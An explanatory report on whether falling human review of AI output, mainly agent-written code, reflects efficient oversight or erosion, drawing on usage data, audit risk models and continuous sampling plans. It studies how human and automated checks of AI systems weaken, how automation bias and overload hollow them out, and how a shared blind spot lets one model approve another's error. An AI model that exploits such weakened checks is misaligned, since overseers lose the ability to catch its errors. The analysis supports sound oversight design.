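# Falling Human Review Effort in AI Oversight: Maturity or Erosion

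## What does falling human review effort mean?

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work usually ask people to check the output. For example, a programmer reads an AI agent's code before it goes live, and a radiologist looks over a scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed. Human review effort is the time people spend on this checking. As AI systems improve, people spend less time checking each piece of work. This can mean that checking has become more efficient, or that the review step remains but people no longer really check the work.

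Suppose a team uses an AI system to draft replies to insurance claims. Last year its reviewers rejected one draft in ten. This year they reject one in thirty and spend half as much time on review. Two explanations fit these figures. The system may make a third as many mistakes as it did, in which case the reviewers are right to work faster. Or it may make as many as before, and the reviewers have stopped reading closely after months of drafts that looked fine.

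A team has efficient oversight if it spends less human time on review and still catches and corrects at least as large a share of the serious errors. If the review step continues as before but has become less effective at catching and correcting errors, the team has hollowed-out oversight.

### Oversight, assurance and effort

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with authority to influence its operation or effects, for example by stopping it mid-run, reversing a bad decision or adjusting its settings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. Neither definition specifies how many hours people must spend on oversight.

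*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. On this view, a decline in oversight does no harm as long as the need for it falls at least as fast.

Assurance is evidence from checking that a system does what its makers or users say it does. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties it to a defined scope of use, so good evidence about routine claims would not show how the system handles unusual ones. Evidence also needs a sound argument connecting it to the conclusion. Without one, *Testing and Evaluation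 of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns, there is only the appearance of assurance. For example, ten thousand approvals from the claims team are evidence of good drafts only if its reviewers would have rejected bad ones.

Review effort has several parts, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose reviewers spent 100 hours on 1,000 outputs last year and 200 hours on 4,000 outputs this year. Total hours doubled, but time per output fell from six minutes to three.

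Those three minutes are an average, and they hide a further choice. The reviewers may have opened every output and given it three minutes, or opened one in four and given it twelve. Coverage, the share of outputs a person looks at, is 100% in one case and 25% in the other. Depth, how closely a person examines each of them, differs just as much. With time as the measure of depth, the parts fit together like this:

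total hours = number of outputs × coverage × time per examined output

Time is a rough measure of how deeply someone reviews an AI system's output. Chan and colleagues point out that a person may spend fewer minutes on the output but work harder during them.

In open-source projects, the share of code changes that people review has held steady where no AI use was detected, but the depth of review, as far as comments show it, has fallen by about half. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed pull requests, the proposed code changes that programmers submit for approval, at 224 organisations. Among requests with no detected AI use, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate on these requests,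 and to 36% of that rate on requests with traces of AI use. Comments would also thin out if the added lines were mostly routine, and Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to investigate, not as proof that understanding has declined.

Minutes of review per output don't measure all oversight effort. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a slow decline in accuracy across many scans. An organisation that moves people from real-time to systemic oversight will record less review per output, though those people are still overseeing the system.

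### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The reviewer looks for signs of problems in mostly sound work and decides when they are strong enough to act on. Each decision has one of four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for a hypothetical reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer rejects or changes the output | Reviewer accepts the output |
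|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 40 hits | 10 misses, which become escaped errors |
| Output is correct | 19 false alarms | 931 correct acceptances |

The hit rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, here 19 of 950, or 2%. An escaped error is one that passes review and takes effect. The override rate, 59 of 1,000, counts both hits and false alarms, so the claims team's drop from one in ten to one in thirty is hard to interpret.

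Hit rate alone is a poor measure, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of people who work with AI, where scoring only hits rewards suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a 99% hit rate alongside a 58% false-alarm rate. An overseer with those rates rejects nearly all of the bad outputs and more than half of the good ones. The study also records whether the overseer named the rule that an output broke, because a suspicious overseer can reject a bad output by luck.

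Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of skill, d′, and a measure of caution, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer tells good work from bad more reliably. A higher c means the reviewer wants stronger evidence before rejecting anything. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.6.

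Suppose the hit rate falls to 50%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, d′ drops to about 2.1, and the reviewer has become worse at telling good work from bad. If false alarms also fall, to 0.2%, d′ stays near 2.9 while c rises to about 1.4, which means the reviewer can still tell good from bad but has become reluctant to object. The reviewer misses more errors in both cases. More time or training might help with lost skill, but reluctance more likely comes from instructions and incentives. These figures are unreliable when samples are small. For example, a reviewer who catches three errors out of three has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, giving a hit rate of 3.5 out of 4.

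Filling in the table requires ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of both the system and the reviewer. In ordinary work, a team sees only that its reviewer rejected 59 outputs and accepted 941. It learns later, if at all, about the ten errors the reviewer missed.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes reviewers miss errors they would otherwise catch. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with a reliable system, because people have good reason to attend to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can develop into what psychologists call learned carelessness. A good record can therefore justify lighter checking and also weaken the checking that remains.

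### Four causes of a decline

Human review effort can fall because the AI system makes fewer errors. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from its Claude models less and less often for a year. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the task clearly succeeded and the user didn't have to correct anything. The trend fits a better system, but staff who had stopped noticing mistakes would also make fewer corrections, and the success rate cannot rule that out.

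Oversight can be efficient when errors fall, but fewer errors do not guarantee that it is. If a system makes 100 serious errors and reviewers catch 80%, 20 escape. If a later version makes 30 and reviewers catch half, 15 escape. The public is somewhat safer even though the oversight is worse. That may be tolerable until the system changes or is given unfamiliar work, when the organisation will need the error-catching ability it has lost.

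Better targeting also reduces effort. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to review 82 AI-graded test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

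At Meta, a model scores each proposed code change for its risk of causing incidents in live products. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and capturing 60% of those that cause incidents. If reviewers read only the flagged changes and caught 90% of the bad ones, they would stop 54% of incident-causing changes. That is better than a hasty review of every change that catches 40%, but worse than a careful one that catches 70%. Targeting is compatible with efficient oversight when the risk score is good and reviewers use the time saved to examine the flagged changes more closely.

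Machines can take over the checks themselves. Meta's RADAR system passes eligible changes through fixed rules, the risk score, a language model that reads the code, and automated tests. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR handles only changes that already look safe, and Adams and colleagues say their comparison is not a causal estimate.

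Replacing human reviewers with an automated check counts as efficient oversight if tests show that the check catches at least as large a share of serious errors as the reviewers did. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises the harder problem of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. If both models have the same blind spot, the second will approve the first one's mistake.

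Finally, output can outgrow the people available to check it. At Meta, the code in each change that a person merged grew by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. In such cases, reviewers spend less time on each output because they have run out of time, although the work needs no less checking. This cause alone is incompatible with efficient oversight, but it can push an organisation towards targeting and automation, as it did at Meta, so a single decline in review effort may have several causes.

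### What an effective overseer needs

Hours and hit rates don't show what makes a reviewer able to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions and call an overseer effective only when all of them hold.

- Causal power means that the overseer can actually change what happens. Someone watching a factory robot needs a stop button that works. With a broken one, that person can only look on.
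- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it. A physician with little experience of a disease is less likely to notice that an AI system has misdiagnosed it.
- Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
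- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist overseer of a university admissions system might deliberately overwrite high rankings for applicants of colour.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. None requires a fixed amount of time, so a team can halve its review hours and still meet all four. A team can also fail them without any visible change in procedure, even though its reviewers can still reject AI output. Time pressure reduces what reviewers know about each case, and long uneventful stretches weaken their attention. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

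### Maturity or erosion

Those who see falling review effort as maturity argue that reading every output closely suited systems that failed often. Once the systems improve, the practice uses scarce attention on work that is nearly always sound, and *Beyond Code Generation* notes that a rule of reading every line limits output to the speed of human review. In their view, people do more good by focusing on risky changes, hard cases and the design of the checks. Chan and colleagues list ways automation could narrow the oversight gap: it can free researchers' time for oversight, AI systems leave fuller logs than human workers do, and software can be monitored continuously in a way that staff would find intolerable. By analogy, they note that developers who moved from low-level machine instructions to higher-level languages could write more complex programs that still behaved roughly as intended.

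Those who see falling review effort as erosion point first to the volume of AI output. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before any single output becomes too hard for an expert to understand, and that approval without comprehension is meaningless. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Chan and colleagues observe that researchers may use the time they save on checking to make AI more capable, which can increase the need for oversight. People who no longer do the work may also lose the skill to judge it. Few reported errors would then be weak reassurance, because the people who would have noticed them have stopped looking.

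## How far has human review fallen?

The clearest decline is in how often people approve an AI agent's actions one by one. Review of finished code seems to have fallen in some settings and risen in others. The total time people spend on review seems to be rising because there is much more to check. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development, where companies adopted agents early and tools record who approved what.

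### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user switches on auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different levels of experience who all signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. This is a rough measure of coverage, since nobody has to look at an auto-approved action before it happens.

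Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

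Anthropic interprets the pattern among users as a change in how they oversee Claude. New users approve every step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

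Interruption counts do not show whether users caught errors or how many they missed. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was correcting Claude or supplying missing technical context, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with a correction or missing context in about 3% of turns. That could be most of the turns that needed it or a small fraction, and finding out would require knowing which turns contained errors.

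The rise in interruptions may also come from the settings. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user with auto-approval on has to interrupt, so the same vigilance would produce more interruptions. People who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who tried the tool ten times. They had to average about five sessions a day between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February.

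*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, held in July and August 2025. These developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never actively looked at an agent's reasoning. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This is weak evidence against the idea that experienced users watch agents closely, because the sample is small, the behavior is self-reported, and most of the tasks were short enough to leave little to watch.

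The same developers put in a good deal of work before the agent started, writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete, and arguing over plans with it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an extreme case, a solo developer who ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. The developer writes detailed plans, uses an automated gate to check the result, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. A count of review minutes per change would record almost none of this effort.

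Counts of human messages have a similar weakness. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a third-party chart of an earlier Anthropic study, shows human turns per task falling from 6.2 to 4.1 under the label "Human Oversight Reduction". But a human turn can be a new instruction or an answer to a question, so people may have been steering less without checking less.

Human involvement is lower on harder work. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so,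 people stop approving each step because the task is long, rather than because they have found the work to be safe.

### Code that nobody reviewed

Coverage is easier to measure for finished code because hosting sites such as GitHub record reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% were reviewed only by other agents, which leaves about 16% with a recorded review by a person. The true share is probably higher, since maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

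Review of agents' work on GitHub has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of projects with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. The share of all agent-written requests that got no review fell from over 50% to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. The sample contains only projects that use agents, so it describes how those projects changed and has no comparison group. The drop in unreviewed code also doesn't necessarily mean more human attention, because reviews in the popular projects were often not written by people.

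Bodkin and colleagues counted only human reviews, using data on between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research and development projects. They use the term "fleet operators" for the 42 contributors who each had at least 300 merged requests in some quarter. The review rate for this group fell below 30%, compared with roughly 80% for other people's requests with no detected AI use. Among everyone else, requests with traces of AI use were reviewed less often than those without, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. Low review rates therefore seem to be concentrated among people who submit many requests. Some fleet operators may not use AI at all, since they are defined only by volume.

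Comparisons between AI-assisted and human-only code also reflect differences in who submits it. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, 67.5% of AI-assisted requests came from developers with no prior ownership of the code, compared with 61.0% of human-only requests. A careful project would review newcomers more closely whatever tools they used.

The main telemetry on unreviewed code inside companies comes from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Osmani reports its March 2026 finding that pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high AI use. Osmani attributes the rise to reviewers being unable to keep up, rather than to anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

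The 31.3% increase is hard to interpret without a starting level. If it refers to the share of merges, a team that began at 10% would now be at 13%, and one that began at 40% would be at 53%. If it refers to the number of pull requests, review coverage may have improved, because developers were also merging considerably more of them. But the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled in the same data, which makes a harmless explanation less likely. Faros sells products in this market, and Osmani warns that its framing is not neutral.

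Two other widely quoted kinds of figure are weaker evidence of review coverage than they appear. In October 2026 the news site Decrypt reported, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures human involvement in producing code. A single instruction might count as steering, and a person might still review the other 12%. Merge rates are also a poor guide to coverage. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compares an industry claim that 80% of pull requests get no human comments once AI review is on with a sample of 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI tools reviewed and 68% of those that only people reviewed. This suggests that human reviewers still affect the outcome, though people may also choose to review the more promising requests.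 The merge rates neither confirm nor refute the 80% claim.

### How closely people read

Human comments per line of code have fallen by more than half in the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, but another measure of depth has risen. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect closer attention or more faults in the code. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to reread everything after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else.

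The best recent survey evidence comes from LeadDev, which questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% say developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. By these accounts, review coverage is high, but depth looks weaker. 58% say they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% say they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% are very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

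These are opinions, and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if human reviewers look overstretched. The survey cannot show whether shallower reading does harm. Few of the organisations could tell, since only 22% of respondents say their organisation tracks defects that reach production.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe how developers who don't read the code take the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim for anything odd, and trust the agent in areas they don't know well. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log of that review would show that every line was reviewed, possibly with plenty of time spent on each, but the developer was poorly placed to spot a subtle mistake.

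Practice varied widely. Another of the 17 approved every line of serious work individually, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code behaved. Several relaxed their checks for prototypes, where mistakes do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can inspect, but they do not determine which shortcuts are safe.

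Human review was not always careful to begin with. Osmani reports that only 16% of pull requests at Anthropic received a substantive review before the company introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. Reviewers had previously approved many changes after only a glance. Anyone who assumes that past reviewers read closely will therefore overstate how much human review has declined.

### More hours, and far more output

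Direct measurements of total review hours are scarce. In a 2026 survey by the software company BairesDev, cited by Kerner, 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. Anthropic says people spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, but this includes giving instructions and waiting as well as checking.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of one workplace. By August 2026, agents there worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, this count adds up the hours of agents running in parallel, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes a 40-hour week for every employee. The ratio shows how much more there is to oversee, but does not measure how much overseeing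 people do.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Over the study period, the share of sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Meta-work includes building dashboards, planning for other agents and reviewing their output, so part of the rise is a move towards systemic oversight and part is ordinary management.

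Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents produce. They assumed 0.75 words per token, the unit in which language models produce text, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. For non-technical staff as a whole, the answer was about half the working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly figures by department:

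| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Most that a person could read in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | all of it |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | all of it |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

The last column is 40 divided by the hours needed, which assumes that people spend their entire 40-hour week reading. Much of an agent's output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so the real burden is smaller, but checking code takes longer than reading prose at 250 words a minute. The estimate is best taken as evidence that engineers at Anthropic cannot read everything, however diligent they are.

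Some evidence suggests that quality has held up. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted it. This supports the view that lighter review has done little damage so far. But developers delete and revert the faults they notice, so the comparison would miss undiscovered errors in both kinds of code. Even if the rate stays the same, the total number of bad changes rises as output grows.

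### The capacity problem

The number of commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer at Anthropic reached 5.1 times its December 2025 level. If engineers spent as many hours on review as before, review time per commit fell to about a fifth of what it was. If they doubled their hours, it still fell to about two fifths. Average review time per item falls whenever output grows faster than reviewer hours, and the quality of the work affects only how much harm that does.

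Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns this into a condition for real oversight:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each output needs for a review of the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or examine them less thoroughly than the organisation requires. Better AI can help keep V × L within C if it reduces L, for instance by producing work that is easier to check. An organisation can also make reviewer time appear sufficient by quietly lowering the depth it expects.

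Naito cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after a promotion that cuts the hours allotted to each application, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Reviewers can find it hard to notice that they are overloaded. The hypothetical reviewer from before, again, caught 40 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and missed 10. Suppose a better system then produces 5,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, and the reviewer, now hurried, catches only 60 of the 100 errors. The reviewer is catching more errors than before, but 40 get through, four times as many as with the old system.

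Hiring helps for a limited time if the load, V × L, keeps compounding. With fixed capacity, the time until the load exceeds it is

t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)

where s is current capacity divided by current load, and g is the yearly growth rate of the load. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load buys 11.4 years. If the load doubles every year, doubling the reviewers buys exactly one. Slowing the growth itself has a much larger effect, which is why Naito proposes a cap on the amount of material that enters review.

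Naito's model is theoretical, and its growth rates are assumptions. It concerns fields such as patent examination and academic peer review, where anyone can submit and no mechanical test can establish that a submission is correct. A software company is better placed because it can limit what its agents produce and run automated tests on the results. In the model, the load never overtakes review capacity if that capacity compounds at least as fast. Hiring is unlikely to achieve that, so the outcome depends largely on whether AI can speed up reliable checking as much as it has sped up production.

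## When does a good record justify fewer human checks?

An organisation can best defend lighter checking if it has tested its other safeguards against errors and has a rule for restoring full checks when errors return. Financial auditors and factory inspectors have worked on this basis for decades. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, lets them examine a sample of a company's transactions. PCAOB's *AS 2315* weighs the cost of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion would do, and treats full examination as seldom worthwhile.

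An auditor can look at every document and still miss an error, so a hurried review of everything may find less than a careful review of a well-chosen subset. This is the best argument for the maturity view, in which reviewers focus their limited attention where errors are likely or serious.

### The auditor's risk model

PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to matter. Audit risk has three components:

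- Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises in the first place, before any safeguards act on it.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's own safeguards fail to prevent it or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it as well.

Multiplied together, they give the overall risk:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

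For the insurance team that reviews AI-drafted replies, inherent risk would be the chance that the system writes a seriously wrong reply. Control risk would be the chance that automated checks miss it, and detection risk would be the chance that the human reviewer then misses it too.

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the most cautious assumption. If the company's controls would miss a misstatement half the time, control risk is 50% and detection risk can be 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% = 5%. The company then improves its controls, and the auditor lowers the assessed control risk to 20%. Detection risk can rise to 25%, so the auditor can test a smaller sample and still keep audit risk at 5%.

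This works only if the 20% is right. If the controls in fact still miss half of all misstatements, the true audit risk is 100% × 50% × 25% = 12.5%. The more generous the mistaken assessment, the worse the result:

| Assessed control risk | Detection risk the auditor allows | Audit risk if control risk is really 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |

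An auditor who rates the controls too harshly does some unnecessary work but usually reaches the right conclusion, whereas rating them too generously leads to a smaller sample that is less likely to expose the mistake. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to obtain evidence from tests of the controls before relying on them to assess control risk below the maximum. By the same logic, the insurance team could cut human review after testing its automated checks on replies with known errors, but not merely because the checks had raised few alarms, since broken checks would also raise few.

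The PCAOB divides detection risk between broad analytical tests, such as comparing an account with what the auditor would expect, and detailed tests of individual items. If control risk is 50% and the analytical tests would miss a misstatement 30% of the time, the detailed tests can miss it 33% of the time and the auditor still meets the 5% target. If the other layers already bring the risk to 5% or less, the auditor may not need the detailed tests at all. The same reasoning would justify removing all human review of individual AI outputs, provided that the remaining layers work as well as the organisation believes.

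The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful for AI output because the errors that get past automated tests are often ones that people also find hard to see. A reviewer might catch 75% of all errors but only 40% of those that get past the tests. With control risk at 20%, the model would then give an overall risk of 5%, when the true figure would be 12%. PCAOB cautions that the model leaves out some factors that affect risk. The model also treats as negligible the chance that an auditor sees an error and fails to recognise it. For someone reviewing a long run of mostly correct AI output, that chance may be the largest risk.

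The auditor's model allows some reductions in checking that the definition of efficient oversight doesn't. Say inherent risk falls from 100% to 50% because the AI system has improved, while control risk stays at 50%. Detection risk can then double from 10% to 20% while overall risk stays at 5%. But the controls and reviewers together now miss 10% of the errors that arise, up from 5%, so the oversight doesn't meet the definition of efficient.

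Sampling suits some work better than others. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one where a single mistake could exceed the total error they can tolerate, and to sample only from the rest. They must also sample from a population that could contain the error they are looking for. An auditor cannot find unrecorded debts by sampling recorded ones. Likewise, an insurer that reviews only the claims its AI system rejected will not find the claims it wrongly paid, however good its record on rejections.

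### Inspecting less after a clean run

In 1943 the American engineer Harold Dodge published an inspection plan for factories that produce a continuous stream of items. Under the plan, the amount of inspection depends on what the inspector has recently found. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how it works:

1. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects.
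2. The inspector then checks only a fraction f of the items.
3. On finding a defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

The share of items that the inspector checks over the long run follows from the average length of each phase. Let p be the share of items that are defective, and q = 1 − p the share that are sound. To get k sound items in a row, the inspector first has to get k − 1 in a row and then check one more. With probability p that item is defective, and the count starts again from zero. If E(k) is the average number of checks needed for a run of k, then

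E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + p × E(k), so E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) ÷ q

Starting from E(0) = 0 and repeating this i times gives the average length of the full-checking phase, u:

u = (1 − q^i) ÷ (p q^i)

In the sampling phase, an item sends the inspector back to full checking only if the inspector picks it and it is defective. The chance of that is fp, so the phase lasts on average

v = 1 ÷ (fp)

items. The inspector checks all u items in the full-checking phase and fv of the v items in the sampling phase, so

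average share inspected = (u + fv) ÷ (u + v)

Take i = 50 and f = 0.1. When 1% of items are defective, u is about 65 and v is 1,000, so the inspector checks about 165 of every 1,065 items, or 15.5%. When 5% are defective, u rises to about 240 and v falls to 200, so the inspector checks about 260 of every 440 items, or 59%. The plan increases inspection automatically as soon as defects turn up more often.

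All this assumes that the inspector recognises every defect. If the inspector catches only a share h of them, the plan responds only to that share, so hp replaces p in the formulas for u and v. For example, if 5% of items are defective and the inspector catches 14% of the defects, the process appears to have a defect rate of 0.7%.

| True defect rate | Share of defects the inspector recognises | Share of items inspected | Share of inspected items rejected | Defects that escape, as a share of all items |
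|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 15.5% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 59% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 14% | 13.6% | 0.7% | 4.9% |

A manager who sees only the inspection records could not tell the good process with a perfect inspector from the bad process with a poor one. Both show light inspection and few rejections, and the bad process looks slightly better even though almost six times as many defects escape from it. To tell them apart, the manager would need to know the inspector's hit rate, which they could estimate, for example, by planting known defects.

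With a perfect inspector, the plan limits the average share of defects that get through, however bad the process becomes. ASTM (2011), a standards organisation, calls this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. For i = 50 and f = 0.1, the limit is about 2.2%, which occurs when roughly 4% of items are defective. At higher defect rates, the inspector does so much full checking that fewer defects get through. The inspector who catches 14% of defects lets through more than twice the limit.

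Dodge calculated the limit for a process in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a process in which every item has the same chance of being defective and one defect does not make another more likely. AI systems often violate both conditions. A model update or a new kind of customer question can change the error rate, and a single misunderstanding can produce the same error in hundreds of outputs.

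Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit on the share of items that are missed defects when the process is not under statistical control, but the limit can be much higher. In the worst case for i = 50 and f = 0.1, the process makes no defects during full checking and only defects once sampling begins. After 50 sound items, an average of nine defects get through before the inspector samples one, so missed defects make up nine of every 60 items, or 15%.

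An organisation could easily respond to an AI system's clean record by giving it harder work, which would make errors more common just as reviewers check less of its output. The earlier clean checks covered easier tasks, so they cannot justify the lower sampling rate. A sensible rule would restart full checking whenever the model or its tasks change, even if nobody has found an error.

The formulas also describe long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found that they were very good approximations for Dodge's plan once a production run reached about 2,000 items. Over a few hundred AI outputs, the share inspected could by chance be well above or below the average.

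### Utah's staged reduction

Utah is applying a similar approach to medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised a pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and issues a first prescription. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of how review will decrease:

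| Stage | Patients | Human review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

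In the second stage, physicians still review 100% of cases, but a physician who finds a mistake can no longer stop the prescription and can only correct the treatment after it has begun. Coverage of routine cases falls only in the third stage.

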